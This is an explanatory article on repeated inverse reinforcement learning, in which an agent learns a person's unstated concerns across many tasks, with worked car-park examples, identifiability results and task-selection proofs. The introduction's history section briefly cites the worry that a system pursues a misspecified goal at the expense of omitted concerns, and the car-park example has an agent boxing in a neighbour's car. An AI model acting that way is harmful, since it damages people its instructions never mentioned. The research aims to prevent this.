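# Repeated inverse reinforcement learning: how an agent can learn the concerns a person brings to every task

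## The problem: known tasks and unstated concerns

Repeated inverse reinforcement learning is a machine learning problem in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, works for one person through a long series of tasks. The agent knows the goal of each task. It does not know the concerns the person brings to every task, such as not hurting people, obeying the law and being polite, because people rarely state these in their instructions. It has to learn them from the person's demonstrations, which it may get only after it has done something the person would not have done. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) named the problem and proved the first theorems about it in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

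The motivating example is a working day in which a person gets coffee, drives to the office and deals with co-workers. Each task has its own aim, but the person also wants to stay healthy and solvent and behave decently throughout. Because that is a lot to model at once, a simpler example, a car park, can show how a task's aim and these concerns combine.

Suppose the agent drives the person's car and finds two free spaces. Space A is close to the door, but parking there would block in a neighbour's car. Space B is farther away, but parking there would harm nobody. The person has asked the agent to park near the door and has said nothing about neighbours.

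### What a policy is worth

The standard model for choices like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and transition rules that give the probability of each next state once the agent takes an action. It also has a starting distribution, a discount factor and a reward, which is a number for each state that the agent collects on arriving there. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

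Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an MDP without its reward an "environment". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the term "reward-free MDP" instead. Separating the reward from the rest of the MDP matters in what follows because one environment can be paired with many different rewards.

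A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward after the first move counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.9 and the third by 0.81.

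From a policy and an environment one can work out how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state. This is the state occupancy. If $s_t$ is the state after $t$ moves, then

$$\eta^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front makes the entries of the vector sum to 1. Suppose the car park has three states, the gate, space A and space B, and a parked car stays where it is. A policy that drives straight from the gate to B has occupancy $(0, 0, 1)$. When $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that loops back to the gate once before driving to B has occupancy $(0.1, 0, 0.9)$, because the first arrival has a tenth of the total weight.

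The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect to collect. At step $t$ the expected reward is the sum, over all states, of the probability of being in the state times the reward there. Collecting the terms state by state instead of step by step gives

$$V^\pi = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} r(s_t)\right] = \sum_s r(s)\,\eta^\pi(s) = r \cdot \eta^\pi .$$

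So the value is the dot product of the reward vector and the occupancy vector, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Many papers leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, which rescales every value equally and doesn't change how policies rank. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* assigns rewards to state-action pairs, so its occupancy vector is longer, with one entry per pair. Amin and colleagues use one entry per state.

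Much of the later mathematics relies on two consequences of the formula. First, if a reward is the sum of two parts, the value of any policy is the sum of its values under each part. Second, a policy affects its value only through its occupancy, so the person can show the agent what they want by showing an occupancy, without specifying what they would do in states they never reach.

### Adding what the person cares about

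In the repeated setting a task is a pair $(E, R)$, where $E$ is an environment and $R$ is the task reward, which belongs to that task alone. The agent knows both completely. The person has a further reward, $\theta^*$, which is the same in every task and which the agent cannot see. This is the background reward. In each task the person acts so as to maximise the sum of the two:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi\; (\theta^* + R)\cdot \eta^\pi .$$

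All the tasks share one set of states, since otherwise the agent could not carry anything over from one task to the next. The transition rules, the starting distribution and $R$ may differ between tasks. Amin and colleagues also require every entry of $\theta^*$ to lie between $-1$ and $1$. The agent starts with a prior set $\Theta_0$ of background rewards it considers possible, which must include the true one. If the agent knows only the bounds on the entries, $\Theta_0$ contains every vector within them.

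Here is the car park with numbers.

| Space | Task reward $R$ | Background reward $\theta^*$ | Worth to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (near the door, boxes in the neighbour) | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| B (further off, harms nobody) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

An agent that follows $R$ alone parks in A, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. It plans correctly for the task as written, but the person gets 0.1 when they could have had 0.3.

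A larger task reward can reverse the person's choice. On a wet day, with heavy shopping in the boot, A might have a task reward of 0.9 while B stays at 0.3. The sums are then 0.5 and 0.3, so the person takes A despite the concern about the neighbour. In an additive model, a large enough task reward can outweigh any concern, which is one reason to doubt that the model suits rights or laws.

### Surprises

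The agent's loss in round $t$ is the gap between the best value available to the person and the value of what the agent proposes to do, both measured with the person's full reward:

$$\ell_t = (\theta^* + R_t)\cdot\left(\eta^{\pi^*_t} - \eta^{\pi_t}\right).$$

The person is surprised when $\ell_t$ exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$, fixed in advance. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, parking in A is a surprise because it loses $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. Going once round the gate and then parking in B is worth $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ if the gate itself carries no reward. The loss is only 0.03, so the person is not surprised. The word "surprise" may be misleading, since the detour would look odd to anybody watching, but only the loss matters in the definition. An agent can behave quite unlike the person and never surprise them, as long as the results are nearly as good by the person's own standards.

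Only the person can tell when a surprise has happened, because the formula contains $\theta^*$. After one, the agent learns that B beat A by more than 0.1 in the person's reward:

$$\theta^*(B) + 0.3 - \theta^*(A) - 0.5 > 0.1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta^*(B) - \theta^*(A) > 0.3.$$

The true gap is 0.4, but the agent knows only a lower limit on it. Suppose that the next day A has a task reward of 0.45 and B has 0.3. The task favours A by only 0.15, which is below that limit, so the agent can choose B without another demonstration. It has used the person's behaviour in one task to choose correctly in a second, which is the kind of generalisation that the setting is about.

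### Who chooses the tasks

Amin and colleagues study two protocols, and they differ in where the tasks come from.

In one setting, the agent chooses any environment and task reward, the person demonstrates the best behaviour for that task, and the agent narrows down the possible values of $\theta^*$ before choosing the next task. The goal is to pin down the background reward with as few demonstrations as possible. The agent is not trying to be useful yet, and surprises play no part. In the car park, it could ask for one demonstration in which A's task reward is 0.35 above B's and another in which it is 0.45 above. The person would park in B the first time and in A the second, so the agent would learn that the background reward favours B by between 0.35 and 0.45.

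In the other protocol the tasks come from outside, and a round goes like this:

1. The agent sees the environment $E_t$ and the task reward $R_t$.
2. It commits itself to a policy $\pi_t$.
3. If the loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the person shows nothing and the next task arrives.
4. If the loss is larger, the person shows the occupancy of an optimal policy, and the agent can revise what it holds possible.

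The score is the total number of surprises over the whole sequence of tasks, however long it is. Amin and colleagues assume nothing about how the tasks arise. Even if an adversary who has watched the agent's earlier decisions picks each task to cause a surprise, the number of surprises has a finite bound. The agent no longer has to learn $\theta^*$ fully. If no task ever involves one of the person's concerns, the agent can remain ignorant of it without adding to the score. For the same reason, an agent that has gone a thousand tasks without a surprise may still surprise the person on the next one.

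This second protocol is closer to how an assistant works, taking jobs as they come. It is also demanding for the person, who has to judge a policy by its whole occupancy, where an ordinary observer sees a single drive, and has to know the best policy in order to show it. Amin and colleagues later relax the first requirement by letting both sides work with single trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

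The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on that year's main machine learning conference, took the paper's results as a reason to let agents choose their own training tasks. It reasonably cautioned that people might find those tasks harder to interpret. But it wrongly stated that there is no upper bound on mistakes when the agent cannot choose its tasks; the paper proves that there is one.

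### Neighbouring problems

Imitation learning, in its usual narrow sense, means learning the expert's policy without the reasons behind it. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish asking how an expert solves a task from asking why the expert behaves that way, though they still classify inverse reinforcement learning as a branch of imitation learning. An agent that had only copied the person's parking would go to B every day, even on the wet day when the person takes A.

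Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models the problem as a two-player game. In Hadfield-Menell's slides on it, the human picks a reward function and the robot picks actions to maximise that reward. Both act in the same environment, so the human can take extra steps to reduce the robot's uncertainty. In the repeated setting, the person doesn't teach in this way and only does what is best for the task. Amin and colleagues note that the cooperative game has a single task, and they suggest combining it with the repeated setting.

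Inverse reward design, presented at the same conference as the 2017 paper, is easy to confuse with repeated inverse reinforcement learning because it also involves a written reward and a true one. In the Future of Life Institute's description, the agent treats the designer's written reward as evidence about the true one. The designer presumably chose a reward that led to the right behaviour in the training environment, but if lava appears later, the agent cannot tell whether the designer would have wanted it to avoid lava. In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the agent accepts the task reward as correct but incomplete and gets its evidence from what the person does.

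The remaining option is plain inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. Most work since has used data from one fixed environment. An agent with only one task may not need to find the true reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the agent may never recover that reward. Their guarantee covers the task that the expert demonstrated. In a new task, the agent has to add the old concerns to a new $R$, and a wrong guess about them can do damage.

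### Where the idea came from

The work began with a complaint that, in the single-task problem, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Most researchers had dealt with this by using rules of thumb to prefer one explanation over another. In a January 2016 preprint written at the University of Michigan, Amin and Singh proposed collecting better evidence. Their learner watches the same subject act optimally in several environments that it selects, and looks for the rewards that fit everything it has seen. They were thinking less of assistants than of experimenters, such as a psychologist who can rebuild a maze to learn what motivates a mouse, or somebody who asks a driver to take a vehicle over different kinds of terrain.

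That preprint already contains much of the later setting, including the definition of an environment and the idea of a learner that picks its own tasks. But the subject has only one unknown reward, with no task reward added to it. The learner also never acts on the subject's behalf, so its actions cannot surprise the subject.

Singh presented the newer version in a talk on AI safety in May 2017, and the paper with Jiang followed that December at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in Long Beach. By then the motive had widened. The paper refers to the worry that a designer will misspecify a reward by leaving out something that matters, and that the system will pursue the stated goal at the expense of whatever is missing. It cites Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, the research priorities that Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published in 2015, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*,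 by Dario Amodei and colleagues, from 2016. Splitting the reward into a known part and an unknown part makes one piece of that worry precise enough to prove theorems about. The split assumes that the omission is the same in every task, so it doesn't cover a designer who gets the coffee task wrong in a way that has nothing to do with driving.

The NIPS referees for *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) liked the problem and wanted to see more of how it would work in practice. One found the examples in the introduction too broad, "a little too 'strong AI'", and asked for a crisper one that readers could keep in mind while following the algorithms. Another could not yet judge whether the approach would be tractable in interesting domains. The paper is entirely theoretical, and the third referee wished it had some empirical results.

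## What observed behaviour can reveal about a reward

Many different rewards could explain why the person parks in space B, and watching the same drive again wouldn't help the agent tell them apart. If the agent could watch the person in as many tasks as it liked, how much it could learn would depend partly on whether each task has a known reward of its own, and whether the person always takes the best action or only usually does.

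### The rewards that fit one demonstration

Ng and Russell worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* which rewards make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh restated their condition for rewards that come on arrival in a state, as in the car park. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Let $P_\pi$ be the same table for somebody who follows the policy $\pi$, and write $r$ for the person's total reward, $\theta^* + R$. Then

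$$w = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r = r + \gamma P_\pi r + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 r + \dots$$

has one entry per state, which is the worth of arriving there and following $\pi$ ever after. The policy is optimal if and only if

$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,w \ge 0 \quad\text{for every action } a,$$

where the inequality has to hold in every state. In other words, somebody following $\pi$ could never gain by taking a different action once and then going back to $\pi$.

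In the car park, the driver at the gate can go to A, go to B or loop back to the gate. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a car that stays in B for ever collects a discounted total of $10\,r(B)$, so $w(B) = 10\,r(B)$, and likewise $w(A) = 10\,r(A)$. Arriving at the gate and then driving to B is worth $w(\text{gate}) = r(\text{gate}) + 9\,r(B)$. Driving straight to B is therefore optimal when $10\,r(B)$ is at least as large as both $10\,r(A)$ and $r(\text{gate}) + 9\,r(B)$, which simplifies to $r(B) \ge r(A)$ and $r(B) \ge r(\text{gate})$. If each entry of $r$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the possible rewards fill a cube, and these conditions hold in a third of it, so even seeing the complete policy only narrows the reward down to that third.

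A reward $r$ that is zero everywhere always passes the test, because $w$ is then also zero and the inequality holds for every policy. Any behaviour is optimal for somebody who cares about nothing. In Amin and Singh's setting, which had no task rewards, no further experiment can rule out this explanation.

Known task rewards rule out the zero-reward explanation. For the total $\theta + R$ to be zero, the background reward would have to cancel the task reward exactly, which in the first car-park task means −0.5 for A and −0.3 for B. Suppose the next task offers 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. A person with that background reward would get 0.1 from A and nothing from B, and would park in A. The real person gets 0.2 from A and 0.3 from B, and parks in B. No single background reward can cancel two task rewards unless they differ only by a constant.

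### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh divide the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability arises when two rewards give the same optimal policies in every possible environment. No experiment could distinguish these rewards, but they can be treated as the same because the difference never affects what the agent does. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any the agent has seen. Observing behaviour in more environments can remove this second kind.

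One example is a mouse in a maze of square cells that always takes the shortest path to a cell $x$. Perhaps only $x$ has a reward, or perhaps another cell, $y$, has a smaller one and the mouse passes through $y$ whenever a shortest path allows. Both explanations fit the mouse's behaviour in this maze. If the experimenter moves the walls, the mouse's new behaviour may show that $y$ has some reward. The mouse may also settle for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, which indicates roughly how large that reward is. If the discount factor is 0.9, a mouse that prefers staying at $y$ after 4 steps to staying at $x$ after 11 must value $y$ at least $0.9^7$, or 48 per cent, as much as $x$.

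The experimental kind can be severe. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Amin and Singh gave one cell a reward of 10, five cells a reward of 1 and the rest 0. They estimated these rewards from a single maze using a rule of thumb from Ng and Russell, which favours small rewards that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives. Even with the best combination of 100 random mazes and several settings of the rule, the largest error in any cell was more than 5, whereas guessing 5 for every cell would have given a largest error of exactly 5.

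### How a task reward reveals the scale

Whether two rewards count as the same depends on whether the tasks have rewards of their own. Take the case without them, where the person maximises $\theta$ alone. Because the entries of the occupancy vector $\eta$ sum to 1, adding a constant $c$ to the reward in every state adds $c$ to the value of every policy, and multiplying the reward by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every value by $\alpha$. Neither changes which policy is best, so

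$$\theta \;\equiv\; \alpha\theta + c \qquad\text{for every } \alpha > 0,$$

where $\equiv$ stands for behavioural equivalence. Amin and Singh also prove the converse: if two rewards that aren't constant behave alike in every environment, they must be related in this way. To have one standard member of each family, they set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The subject doesn't care about the change any more than a shopper cares whether prices are in dollars or cents.

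The definition of equivalent rewards is stricter in the NIPS paper, which includes task rewards. Two background rewards $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are equivalent only if they give the same optimal policies in every environment and with every task reward added. According to Proposition 1, this happens if and only if $\theta - \theta'$ is the same in every state.

Half of the proof is the argument above, that a constant adds the same amount to the value of every policy. For the other half, suppose that the difference isn't constant. Then there are two states $i$ and $j$ with

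$$\theta(i) - \theta'(i) < \theta(j) - \theta'(j).$$

Suppose the task reward is $R = -\theta'$. For a person with background reward $\theta'$, the total reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. For a person with background reward $\theta$, the total is $\theta - \theta'$, which is lower at $i$ than at $j$. Suppose also that one action at $i$ keeps the agent there and another leads to $j$, which the agent cannot leave. Staying at $i$ is then suboptimal for the person with $\theta$ but not for the person with $\theta'$, so the two background rewards are not equivalent.

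Once a task reward is added, doubling the background reward can change what the person does, although it made no difference before. Suppose the person can choose either of two states. They choose the second with both $\theta = (0, 0.5)$ and $2\theta = (0, 1)$. Adding a task reward of $(0, -0.75)$ makes the totals $(0, -0.25)$ and $(0, 0.25)$, so the person with $\theta$ switches to the first state while the person with $2\theta$ stays with the second.

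The task reward provides a scale for measuring how strongly a person holds a background concern, because their behaviour can show how much task reward they will give up for it. Whether an assistant should box in the neighbour's car on a wet day depends on how strong the person's concern is compared with the value of keeping the shopping dry. An assistant that knows the background reward only up to scale can't make that comparison. If the task rewards are in the wrong units, the estimate of $\theta^*$ will be too.

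The remaining constant does not change which policies are optimal, because every policy in Amin, Jiang and Singh's model runs forever. They remove it by setting the reward of one reference state to 0. If the agent could end a task early and stop collecting rewards, adding 1 to the reward at every step would give it a reason to continue.

Proposition 1 also lets the environment vary freely. If the environment is fixed, changing the task reward may leave more than a constant unknown. Suppose every car has to pass a ticket barrier on its first move and never passes it again. The person's dislike of barriers, however strong, lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it never affects a choice. The NIPS paper gives the general rule that the agent may never recover the part of the background reward that lies along a vector $v$ if $v\cdot\eta$ is the same for every policy.

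### Rewards for actions and moves

So far the reward has depended only on the state, but a person may also care about how they get there. If the reward can depend on the present state, the action and the next state, there is a further ambiguity, known as potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, its "potential", and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel, since the amount a move gains from the state it enters is what the next move loses from leaving that state. All that remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the trajectory starts and not on the policy.

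For example, give space A a potential of 1 and the other states a potential of 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The driver gets a bonus of 0.9 for pulling into A and then a penalty of 0.1 at every later step for staying there. Discounted back to the moment of arrival, the penalties add up to 0.9 and cancel the bonus. Someone watching the driver's choices could not tell whether the driver's reward includes this bonus and these penalties.

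Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such additions preserve the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from these additions and changes of scale and constant, any change to the reward may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the MDP. A constant potential shifts every reward by the same amount. When rewards depend on states alone, this shift is the only ambiguity that Proposition 1 leaves. Potential shaping doesn't stop an agent from acting well in new tasks if they all have the same discount factor, as they do in the repeated setting. With a different $\gamma$, the additions would no longer cancel.

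Within a single task, many more changes to the reward leave the policy unchanged. A driver who never loops back to the gate could hate looping twice as much and still drive the same way. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterised all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. Their framework also explains why combining behaviour from several tasks reduces ambiguity about the reward.

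### Experts who usually choose well

A person who always takes the best action shows which option they prefer but not how strongly. If they sometimes take the second best, they give more away. The usual model is an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises the reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of their choices, entropy being a measure of randomness. Such an expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to

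$$\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ now and continuing in the same style. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards 0, the expert comes closer to always taking the best action. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and driving to B has a $Q$ value 0.2 higher than driving to A. The driver then chooses B about 7.4 times as often as A, since $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, and an agent that knows $\lambda$ can work back from the frequencies to the 0.2. Here $\lambda$ supplies the unit that the task reward supplied before.

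But $Q$ mixes the immediate reward with the value of everything that follows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how much this hides when rewards depend on the state and the action. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with $v$ as its value function:

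$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $T$ gives the transition probabilities. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 entries. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The 100 missing numbers are the values $v(s)$, and one environment can never reveal them.

The last two terms of the formula are potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$, averaged over the possible next states, so they depend on the transition probabilities. A change of reward that doesn't affect the expert's policy in one environment will therefore usually affect it in another. In the repeated setting, once the agent knows an entropy-regularised expert's policy exactly, it learns nothing more from a new task reward in the same environment. It can subtract the known $R$ from $f$, but it still doesn't know $v$.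 To learn more, it needs a change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

Cao and colleagues require the following of a second environment. The two MDPs have the same states, actions and reward, but their transition rules $T$ and $\tilde T$ or their discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ differ. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if

$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

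can hold for all states and actions only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. A solution to this equation is a change in the reward that passes for shaping in both environments at once. If there is none beyond the constants, the two policies together fix the reward up to a constant, or else no single reward fits both.

It is hard to check that condition as it stands. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Write $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ for the transition matrices of action $a$ in the two environments, and $n$ for the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

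$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1 .$$

The matrix's rank, which is its number of independent columns, must be exactly one less than full rank, and that difference of one accounts for the constant. In 100 trials with random transition matrices, 18 states and five actions, the rank was 35 every time, as the condition requires.

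If the transition rules are the same and only the discount factors differ, the requirement is simpler: the matrix formed by stacking the differences $T_{a_1}-T_{a_2}$, $T_{a_1}-T_{a_3}$ and so on must have rank $n-1$. The car park meets this requirement because the three actions at the gate lead to three different states, which gives two independent differences, and $n-1$ is 2. Observing two entropy-regularised drivers with the same reward, one more patient than the other, would therefore reveal that reward up to a constant.

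The result for two environments isn't directly comparable with the result for a long series of tasks, because the two assume different information. Cao, Rolland and their colleagues assume that the agent knows $\lambda$ and the exact probability of every action in every state, and no finite number of observations can supply exact probabilities. Amin and Singh's subject shows only which actions are best, which an agent can read off a policy without estimating frequencies. The rank condition is also sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues calculate that with four actions, discount factors of 0.9 and an error of up to 0.01 in each estimated transition matrix, a measure of how far the stacked matrix is from losing rank must exceed about 0.025 as a safety margin. The two-environment result also assumes that the expert's mistakes follow the formula, which real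 people's mistakes may not.

### Knowing enough for the next task

In some settings, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes regardless of what anyone does. A person who enjoys sunshine gets the same extra reward from it under every policy, so their behaviour can't reveal the enjoyment. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified, even up to a constant, if the state contains such a variable, which they call exogenous. Their result is consistent with Amin and Singh's, because Amin and Singh let the experimenter build any environment, including one where the subject can move into the sunshine. If nobody can build such an environment, the agent doesn't need the missing information.

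Rolland and colleagues consider an agent that has watched experts in two environments and now has to act in a third. They show that if the agent would learn nothing new about the reward by watching an expert in the third, then every reward that fits the experts' behaviour in the first two leads to an optimal policy there. They also give a necessary and sufficient rank condition for this. In a grid with 400 states, where random wind pushes the agent, they could not identify the reward. But after four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, a fifth added no information about the reward, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under winds that none of the experts had faced.

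Their second test was a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The matrix had rank 552, well short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour when productivity was far more volatile than in either of the observed environments. Then they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. With only three weights to find, they could identify the reward exactly, without the usual unknown constant. This suggests that a short, correct list of what a person might care about may help an assistant more than extra demonstrations, although the assistant would have to assume that the list is correct, because it couldn't fully check this from the demonstrations.

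Identifiability is all or nothing in these results, but *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a matter of degree. The expert is entropy-regularised, and the reward is again a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, the paper measures how much the expert's policy would respond to a small change in the weights. If the policy wouldn't respond at all, the agent can't detect the change from any number of demonstrations there, either because the change amounts to potential shaping or because it concerns states that nobody can reach. If the policy would respond only slightly, the agent needs many demonstrations. For example, when a driver chooses only between A and B, one who picks each half the time reveals about 250 times as much information per drive about their difference in reward as one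 who picks B 999 times in 1,000.

This gives a bound on the loss from using an estimated reward in a new environment. The bound is large when good behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left unclear. Villin and colleagues prove that, if the agent chooses its environments well from a fixed set, its worst loss across the set falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the set. For environments outside the set, the loss falls at the same rate, except for a bias that further demonstrations can't remove. If the agent has the wrong value for $\lambda$, the guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal under the assumed model.

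An agent can therefore act well with much less than full knowledge of $\theta^*$. The NIPS paper describes the extreme case, in which the same task repeats forever. After one demonstration the agent can copy the person, so it makes no more mistakes and learns nothing more about the background reward.

In the car park, such an agent parks in B every day and knows only that the background reward favours B by more than 0.3. It can't work out from this where the person would park on the wet day, when the task reward favours A by 0.6. If the background reward favours B by 0.4, the person would take A, but if it favours B by 0.7, they would still take B.

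## Choosing tasks in order to learn the background reward

An agent that can set its own tasks can offer the person just enough task reward to make them hesitate over one of their concerns, then observe what they choose, instead of waiting for an informative task to come along. In the NIPS paper, Amin, Jiang and Singh used this idea to prove their Theorem 1. It shows that an agent free to choose any environment and any task reward can learn every entry of $\theta^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ from at most a constant times $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ demonstrations, regardless of the number of states.

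### One yes-or-no question per state

The agent uses the same environment in every task. One state, the reference state, has a background reward and a task reward of 0, and the person cannot leave it. In every other state, the person can either stay or move to the reference state. Each run starts in one of these other states, chosen at random.

Suppose the person starts in state $s$. If they stay for ever, they collect $\theta^*(s) + R(s)$ at every step, which is also the total value of staying because the discount weights add up to 1. Leaving is worth 0, so the person stays if $\theta^*(s)$ is above $-R(s)$ and leaves if it is below. The agent can set this threshold anywhere by changing the task reward $R(s)$. It can tell whether the person stayed from the state occupancy. Occupancy excludes the initial step, so the entry for $s$ is exactly 0 if the person leaves at once.

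At the start the agent knows only that $\theta^*(s)$ lies between −1 and 1. It does a binary search by putting the threshold in the middle, seeing which half contains the true value, and repeating the test on that half. If the true value is −0.37, the search goes as follows.

| Demonstration | Task reward $R(s)$ | Total for staying | The person | Range left for $\theta^*(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
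| 1 | 0 | −0.37 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | stays | −0.5 to 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.12 | leaves | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.005 | stays | −0.375 to −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | −0.0575 | leaves | −0.375 to −0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.3438 | −0.0263 | leaves | −0.375 to −0.3438 |
| 7 | 0.3594 | −0.0106 | leaves | −0.375 to −0.3594 |

The middle of the last range is −0.367, which is off by 0.003. The midpoint after $k$ demonstrations is off by at most $2^{-k}$. This bound is 0.016 after six demonstrations and 0.008 after seven, so an accuracy of 0.01 takes seven demonstrations, and 0.001 takes ten.

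The agent can run this search on all the states at once, because each state has its own task reward and therefore its own threshold. A full demonstration shows what the person does from every starting state, so it gives the agent one yes-or-no answer per state. With 100 states, each demonstration gives 99 answers, and seven demonstrations give the 693 that the agent needs, seven for each unknown number.

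The total is small only because a complete policy counts as one demonstration. If each demonstration were a single run from one starting state, it would give the agent one answer, and the agent would need 693 runs in this environment even if it could choose where each one began.

An estimate this good is enough for any later task with the same states. The entries of an occupancy vector add up to 1, so if every entry of the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the agent misjudges the value of any policy by at most $\varepsilon$. The policy it judges best is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. In the car park example, where the tolerance is 0.1, five demonstrations would be enough to prevent any later surprises.

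Amin and Singh had already proved a version without task rewards in their 2016 preprint. Without a task reward for comparison, the experimenter compares the states with each other, starting with a knockout tournament. In each round, the experimenter pairs off the states, lets the subject stay or move to the partner state, and keeps the state the subject prefers from each pair. With 100 states, seven rounds find the best state and another seven find the worst. These two become the ends of a scale from 0 to 1. In each remaining state, the subject chooses between staying and a lottery that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the best. A binary search finds the $\alpha$ at which the subject is indifferent, to an accuracy of 0.01 after six more rounds. The total is 20 experiments, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

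### What the person would have to demonstrate

One state in the car park example is being parked in space A with the neighbour's car boxed in. To run the search, the agent would have to put the person in that state, give them a reward of 0.375 per step while they stayed, and make sure they could reach the reference state in one move. It would have to do the same for every other state, including any in which somebody has already come to harm. A programmer could build this setup in a simulator, but not on a road or in an office.

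Amin and Singh themselves called it "unrealistic" to suppose that a learner could influence the environment so freely. The NIPS paper describes the free choice of tasks as a "strong assumption", and also gives a result with slower learning for an agent that can set the task rewards but can't change the environment.

In a simulator, the person would have to treat simulated harm as real. Using the method is then close to asking them how much they would want to be paid to put up with each situation, a question economists have long used to elicit preferences. Amin, Jiang and Singh acknowledge the resemblance, but point out that their agent learns only from behaviour and asks no questions. This difference is small when the situation is created only to find out how much the person would want to be paid.

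The search also relies on the person choosing correctly even when the options are very close, because the agent never goes back to check an answer. In the fourth demonstration above, staying is better than leaving by only 0.005. But a mistake on such a close choice adds little error. If the person wrongly leaves in that demonstration, the agent goes on to search between −0.5 and −0.375 and finishes at −0.383, an error of 0.013. If they wrongly leave in the second, where staying is better by 0.13, it finishes at −0.508, an error of 0.138. In both cases the error is at most the reward the person lost through the mistake, plus the usual 0.008. If people make mistakes mostly when two options are nearly equal, as the entropy-regularised model assumes, most mistakes will lead to small errors.

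The assumption about the environments is much harder to defend than the one about exact answers.

### Choosing from a fixed list

An experimenter can usually choose from only a limited range of environments. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make the mouse able to jump between opposite corners. Amin and Singh therefore also considered a fixed list of environments and asked which to try when there is time for only a few.

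Amin and Singh measured how much an experiment reveals by the volume of $K$, the set of rewards that fit all the demonstrations so far. The experimenter aims to make this volume as small as possible, and can weight some rewards more heavily if it has reason to think them more likely.

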